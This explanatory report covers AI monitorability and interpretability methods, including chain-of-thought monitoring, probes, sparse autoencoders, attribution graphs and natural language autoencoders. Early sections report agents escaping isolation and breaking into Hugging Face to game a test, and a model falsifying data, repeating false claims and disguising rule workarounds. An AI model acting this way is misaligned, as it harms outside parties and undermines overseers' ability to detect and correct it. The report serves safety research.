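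OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, and in several tests it largely closed, but it persisted in the health questions and in a test of destructive actions. In a set of programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more often called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate.

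Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, this was because Astra was worse at concealing a violation, though its intent to conceal it was no weaker. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse with Astra.

These findings also weaken some of the evidence that Astra is better behaved. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by having a monitor judge the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less of its misbehaviour, some of the fall from 73 severe flags to 34 could reflect poorer detection. Poorer detection is unlikely to explain the whole fall, given its size, and Astra also did better in tests that looked directly at its actions.

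Other companies report similar monitoring problems, according to Davies and Bearman. Anthropic has raised concerns about monitorability, particularly for its Mythos-class models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Nobody has fully explained the change. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a press report that a new technique improved Astra's performance but made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and says it did not intend the shorter reasoning, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become steadily harder to monitor.

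Written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else, so misconduct that requires a lot of thought should remain visible. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But people outside the company that developed the model may have little reasoning to read. When AISI tested Astra through the interface ordinary users have, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

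### Asking the model

People usually find out what a colleague was thinking by asking. If they ask a language model, it may be unable to report on its internal states, or it may be able to but give a false report.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic examined the first doubt in 2025. He found the direction in a model's latent space that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Because Lindsey had chosen the concept, he could check the answer, which is not normally possible with questions about a model's inner life. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the layer and strength that worked best. In the successful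 cases, it reported the injection before the concept had affected its writing, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

This is evidence of a real but unreliable ability to report on internal states. A model that misses four injections in five provides almost no reassurance when it reports nothing unusual. The details it adds to a correct report may also be confabulation, since the experiment checks only whether it names the right concept. Injected directions are unusual states for a network, so success at detecting them may not carry over to the states that guide ordinary work.

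The second doubt would remain even if models could report their states perfectly. After Astra falsified data in Apollo's research task, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction when a human asked follow-up questions. Mythos 5's answers about harm to real people were accurate, but they did not predict whether it would attack. A person who questioned either model before handing over work would have learned little about the risk.

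### The Hugging Face break-in

The best argument for relying on text comes from a real failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board.

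Many of the agents wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of solving the task. A monitor reading that sentence would not have needed the model's activations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards OpenAI uses on released products would have detected the incident as unsafe, and Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the activity had it been running. Instead, a security alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to the agents on July 19, more than a week after they began using Hugging Face accounts.

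OpenAI's claim is about something that did not happen, and the company has an interest in it, but the quoted reasoning makes it believable. The failure had as much to do with people as with tools. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. Reading the agents' activations would have been just as useless if the results had stayed with that team.

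Investigators then reconstructed the agents' motives from transcripts, without using activations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which also reviewed its models' reasoning, actions and outputs. The agents' text revealed a motive that would have been unclear from their actions alone. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the test's scoring also checked how an agent found its answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, hoping to pass that check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

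A model's written records can be unreliable, so people cannot answer every question about an incident like this from transcripts alone. There is also far more text than people can read. Mills cites a researcher who concluded that humans cannot realistically monitor so much agent activity without more AI. Trust in the agents then depends on trust in the models that read their transcripts.

In its account of the incident on August 26, OpenAI promised to spend significantly more computing power on chain-of-thought monitoring. Eight days later it released Astra, whose chain of thought is harder to monitor. If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

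## How do researchers break a latent space into readable parts?

A monitor that reads activations has to turn thousands of numbers into something people can act on. The tools for this differ mainly in how much a researcher must know in advance. A linear probe tests for a concept the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate features without the researcher specifying what to look for, and an attribution graph links features into an account of how a model reached one particular output.

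### Fitting a probe

To build a probe for medical text, a researcher collects medical and non-medical passages, runs them through the model, and saves each passage's activation at one layer together with its label. A fitting procedure then looks for a direction w and an offset b that make the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

come out near 1 when h is the activation of a medical passage and near 0 when it isn't. The dot product w·h is a score along a direction, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability. The procedure starts from arbitrary values, measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, and adjusts w and b a little at a time until the error stops falling.

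A cruder way to build a probe is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and medical passages average (3, 1) while other passages average (1, 1). The difference gives the direction (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), scores 4 along this direction, which can serve as the threshold. A new passage with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe classifies it as medical. The passage's second number is far above both averages, which might mean something unusual, but the probe gives it no weight because it didn't help separate the two groups.

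Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can often find a direction that fits the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on passages it has not seen. New passages from the same collection show whether it has memorised its examples. Passages of another kind are a harder test. If the medical examples all came from journals, for instance, testing the probe on patients' forum posts would show whether it had learned to detect medicine or academic prose.

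A working probe takes very little compute to run, only one dot product per reading, but it detects only what it was trained to detect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, note that simple tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model, but expect that finding the hypothesis will often be the hardest part. Labels can also be a problem. A probe for deception needs examples in which researchers know that the model is deceiving someone, and researchers cannot label examples of a fault that nobody has imagined.

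### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers could read the network's own units instead of choosing directions. Inside each multi-layer perceptron, the model expands the running total for a token into a longer list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. The model then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds the result back to the running total. If every neuron represented one thing, researchers could label the neurons and use the labels to interpret the model.

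Early attempts to break a latent space into readable parts went badly because some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent to websites, and Korean text. Another, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

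The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. Suppose that a layer has two neurons but must represent three features: legal language with the direction (1, 0), Hebrew text with (0, 1), and DNA sequences with (0.6, 0.8). A DNA sequence at strength 5 produces the activation (3, 4), so the first neuron responds to both legal language and DNA, and the second to both Hebrew and DNA, even though these features are unrelated. Fitting three features into two neurons makes some activations ambiguous. A legal document in Hebrew, with strengths of 3 and 4, would also produce (3, 4), but this does little harm if such documents are rare.

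The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation for it. A network with two neurons and two features could have polysemantic neurons without superposition if the features' directions ran diagonally, so that each feature used both neurons. Most researchers still accepted superposition as the main cause and looked for a way to undo it.

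### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without labels, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences.

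The first half of the SAE, the encoder, decides how strongly each dictionary item is present. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give its usual form:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, W_enc holds one row of weights for each dictionary item, the two b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The output f is a long list of strengths, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that item's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction of the activation:

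x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

In the simplest version, training adjusts both halves to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the items in use and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activation by mixing many items, and nobody could read the result.

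The three invented features can serve as a tiny dictionary. The table shows the encoder's calculation when b_pre is zero, λ is 0.1 and the activation is (3.2, 4).

| Item | Encoder weights | Offset | Result for (3.2, 4) | Strength after ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Hebrew text | (−1.25, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| DNA sequence | (1.25, 1.5) | −5 | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

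The decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (3, 4). The first number is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.54. An SAE could also represent the activation exactly, as 3.2 units of legal language and 4 of Hebrew, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.1 × 7.2 = 0.72. Training favours the less accurate description because its loss is lower, so the SAE can label the text as DNA even if it is a legal document in Hebrew.

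The dictionary items have no names at first. To label one, a researcher collects the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they share. When there are millions of items, language models do this instead. One model writes a description from the examples, and another uses it to predict how active the item will be on other passages. Accurate predictions are evidence for the label, but even a good label can leave things out. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responded to text about Texas law and government, but in the example they were studying, which had nothing to do with law, only the feature's connection to Texas mattered.

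### What the dictionaries leave out

SAEs lose some of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, which may make the predictions even worse. Researchers can't read the missing information, so it could include what an auditor is looking for.

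The features can also mislead. A larger dictionary may split one concept into many narrow features. A general feature may also stop responding to cases that a more specific feature covers, which researchers call absorption. For example, if a feature for European capitals did not activate for Paris because Paris had its own feature, someone monitoring only the general feature would miss references to Paris. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) add in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that both SAEs and probes can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

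The most discouraging evidence came from a practical test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025. The team used probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. It had hoped that probes built from a few SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar requests, because the features would correspond more closely to the model's own concepts. But the ordinary probes worked almost perfectly, and the SAE-based ones did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. The test covered only one task, but Arora and colleagues also note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries.

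These results have little bearing on how well SAEs find things that nobody thought to look for, a job for which probes are no obvious substitute. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), for example, SAEs revealed curve detectors that researchers had not found by examining single neurons. But the results make it hard to regard an SAE's dictionary as a list of the concepts a model really uses.

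### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how they produced an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between them, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain one output token for one prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features involved and their effects on each other.

The method begins with a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. While an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, a transcoder is trained to predict a multi-layer perceptron's output from its input, again using a small number of active features. It is called "cross-layer" because a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. Researchers then run the model with the transcoder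 in place of its perceptrons. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

The imitation is imperfect. On prompts that left out the easiest predictions, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. To study one prompt, researchers therefore add the difference between the replacement's output and the original's back at every step as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

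The corrections do make the links between features easy to calculate. If a feature s has the activation a and its link to a later feature t has the weight w, then s contributes a × w to t. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a link weight of 0.4 would contribute 0.8 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "say a capital" feature contributed 0.6 and an error node −0.1, the total input would be

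0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.3

A full graph can contain millions of links even for a short prompt, so software removes the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes remain, and researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

In the best-known example, Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin", and there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

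Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model must have been using something like the intermediate step "Texas", because changing that step changed the answer as the explanation predicted.

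The evidence for the shortcut is weaker. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network, with workings known in advance, in which the sparsity penalty could lead a transcoder to rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step links while still giving the right outputs. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. This fault could create a link like the direct one from Dallas to Austin.

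Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these examples explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found signs that the model planned its rhymes in advance in about half of the poems they investigated, but could not tell whether it had improvised the other rhymes or planned them in a way the tool did not detect. The first graphs also could not explain why attention moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, reports that several groups have rebuilt attribution graphs for open models.

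A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to test that picture. That is fast for research but very slow for supervision, since each graph explains one token and an agent may write many thousands in a day. Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about safety because they think their method would probably miss important problems, so finding none should only slightly reduce someone's suspicion of a model.

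### Were the neurons readable all along?

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, using its ordinary neurons instead of a dictionary. They traced the answer to 257 neurons that contributed strongly and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's answer in ways that matched the groups' labels.

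They also compared neurons with SAE features on a grammar task in which the model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and checked whether the model could still do the task. Then they fixed only the chosen set and checked whether it no longer could. About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and it took roughly as many SAE features to do the same. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers looked at the output of the whole perceptron, where the contributions of separate neurons are already mixed together. If neurons work this well, it is less clear why researchers need a second network, which introduces its own errors, to untangle them.

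In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. He had helped produce that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found a feature for cars in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he also thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

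Cammarata blames most of the confusion in InceptionV1 on architectural faults that overloaded its later layers, and on weak tools that made these layers look even more confusing. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

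Cammarata's more telling result comes from training versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. If a shortage of neurons led networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the smaller versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. The result is good evidence against superposition in these networks, though it depends on his judgement of what counts as interpretable, and an image classifier may be a poor guide to a language model.

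For language models, his figures are rougher. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or several.

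Cammarata explains much of the remaining untidiness by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning branches out as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses were unrelated. The idea is plausible, but it could make the claim too easy to defend, since almost any two things can be connected by enough small steps. A better test would be whether researchers can use a short description of a neuron to predict how it will respond to new text.

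Cammarata's colleagues ran this test in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study and describe neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison with random text made this fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo. The descriptions work best where a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

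Part of the disagreement may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it pushed the output towards the word "John" (the software is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

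Other results give less support for interpreting neurons individually. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that, across several language models and datasets, even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept respond to other concepts too. However, each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths, so researchers may be able to tell which concept a neuron is responding to by how strongly it activates. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, the main directions in which activations vary gave better explanations than single neurons. This is evidence against treating neurons as the natural units of every network, but weaker evidence against Cammarata's claim about newer designs.

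### Readable neurons and unread computation

*Media Monitor* reports several sceptical replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Potts commented before Goodfire published its measurements, which now provide firmer support for some of the essay's claims about language models.

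Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because they are percentages of different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose role someone can describe. Hilton's figure is about how the whole model works, which has no agreed unit, so it is better read as a judgement of scale than as a measurement. A description such as "favours the word John" covers what one neuron contributes, but not which other neurons caused it to fire on a given occasion or how later layers used its contribution. Biologists have the wiring of the worm's nervous system but lack an account of what it does. Researchers may soon have good descriptions of most of a language model's parts and still be unable to explain most of what those parts do together.

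The number of parts makes this much harder. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of their model they tested raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Allowing the same rise in error in 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

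Suppose, purely for illustration, that Cammarata's estimates held for the largest Gemma model and that 3% of the neurons it needed were not understood. That would leave

286,000 × 0.03 ≈ 8,600

unexplained neurons for every token. Even if all of them had perfect labels, 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs probably don't interact, but somebody has to find out which ones do, and the answer can change with the input. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they were studying simple grammar and the capitals of American states.

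The small loss from switching off weak activations may also hide something important. Bushnaq complained that SAE researchers made their errors look minor by reporting changes in average prediction error, because a small change can represent a lot of lost ability when a model is already good. The same caution applies to the 2.9%. If a behaviour affected one token in ten thousand, destroying it would barely change the average, but rare behaviour matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a database.

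Results on ordinary text may not carry over to strange text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot, since interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody has anticipated. Descriptions of neurons also leave out the attention layers, which combine much of the information from different parts of a text.

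According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says that his findings are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If his findings hold, researchers can work on the model itself without first building an imperfect copy, which would remove a source of error. People would still need a way to find the few interactions that matter among billions.

A probe is usually still a better monitor than single neurons for a danger that developers can already describe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons don't need such examples, which could make them more useful for finding unfamiliar faults. But there are far too many neurons for people to examine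 one by one, and Goodfire already relies on AI agents to describe them.

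## Can a model's internal states be translated into plain language?

The labels that AI agents write for neurons describe a network one part at a time. An auditor would often prefer a few sentences about what a whole activation represents at a given moment. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for producing such sentences, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. An SAE also rebuilds activations, but from the strengths of features that somebody still has to label.

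### From an activation to text and back

The first model, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers prompt it to describe a vector and insert the activation into the prompt where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all. The second model, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a list of numbers the same length as the original activation.

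Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description, R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

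FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error was 0.24, the FVE would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about a model's internal state, and the verbalizer learns to write from those guesses.

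In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer describes an activation and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. If one description led to a squared distance of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training would make descriptions like the first more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start style. By the end of training, the FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

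The descriptions also become more informative. Another model, given only the descriptions, gets better at answering questions about the original text, although some gains are small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. But the loss doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose.

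### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Anthropic's attribution graphs had suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behavior in Opus 4.6 by giving it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times and included quotations from verses that were not in the prompt.

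To find out whether the model was using this plan, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting the original's reconstruction from the edited one's gave a direction d, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

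The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is decent evidence that the description had picked out something that affected the poem, but the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting direction to the activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, although the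 edit did not mention any particular number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, which did not seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public interface.

### Could the two models share a private code?

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people cannot read. For example, the order of the passages or an unusual choice of words might carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Rewriting a description to make it coherent, or compressing it to a few sentences, lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

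Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show that people will understand the text correctly. Suppose a verbalizer used "rewarded" to mean "penalised" and vice versa, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap. The FVE would be the same, but a person would misread every description that contained either word. Paraphrasing would not expose the problem if the two models had swapped the meanings and not just the words. Editing the description and watching the model's behaviour could expose it, because the edit would push the behaviour in the wrong direction. The experiment with odd and even numbers is therefore better evidence than a high FVE that the words mean what they appear to mean.

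Denamganaï also looked for private conventions in two NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different NLA could use the descriptions just as well as the NLA's own reconstructor could. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests that this NLA had developed some private conventions.

### True themes and false details

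The false quotations in the rhyme example are confabulations, false statements that a tool presents as readings of an internal state. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA might correctly identify the dynasty a passage was about but name a king who did not appear in it.

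Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Repetition is useful but limited evidence, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

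In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, although longer training might be expected to remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). The descriptions became more confabulated and worse written as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description gave three wrong names.

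These percentages probably overstate how often the NLAs misdescribe an activation. The judge compared each claim with the text, so it could count a claim as unsupported if the model had inferred something the text did not state. A judge that saw only the same descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be informative but mostly false, if its false details point towards the right kind of activation, such as by naming the wrong king from the right dynasty.

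The warm start strongly influences which false details appear. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It reached nearly the same reconstruction quality as a standard NLA, but the judge found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Much of the plausibility of an NLA's text therefore comes from the warm-start examples, so it is weak evidence that the text is right.

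In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced confabulation by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, with little harm to most other results. Using the judge throughout training instead made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. However, the judge can only check claims about the text. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, where there is usually nothing to check a claim against, so an NLA that has learned to describe the text accurately might still be wrong about everything else.

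Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their version, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations, even when the average stays the same. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but the average is zero with or without it, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the original reward gives the description no credit. Flow-NLA produced fewer writing defects and limited the growth of confabulation without losing much of the useful information, but it did not eliminate false claims.

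### Telling a true account from a similar false one

An auditor needs to distinguish what happened from something similar that did not. Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions make this possible by writing short true accounts of real conversations and changing one or two facts in each to produce false versions. A language model read the NLA's description of one activation from near the end of a conversation and had to pick the true account. In the baseline, the model read a description from a different conversation. Reading the right description gave 12% of the possible improvement over that baseline for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while reading the conversation itself gave at least 92%.

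The descriptions were much better for telling unrelated conversations apart, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The training makes this unsurprising, because a verbalizer never has to rule out a close alternative. Auditors usually read descriptions of many activations, so the test may underestimate what they could learn. But the test was also easy, because all the facts were in the conversation. In a harder test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this influence from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

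NLAs can still reveal things that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the period in which a book was written, and the age group of a blogger. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations apparently contained information that the model could not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so a good enough reader might not have needed the NLA. But people supervising a model stronger than any reader they trust would not have such a reader available.

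Bazzani and Mossing found that with more training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for showing which mathematical technique a model was using, even as reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, and training teaches it to fill that space with whatever helps rebuild the activation.

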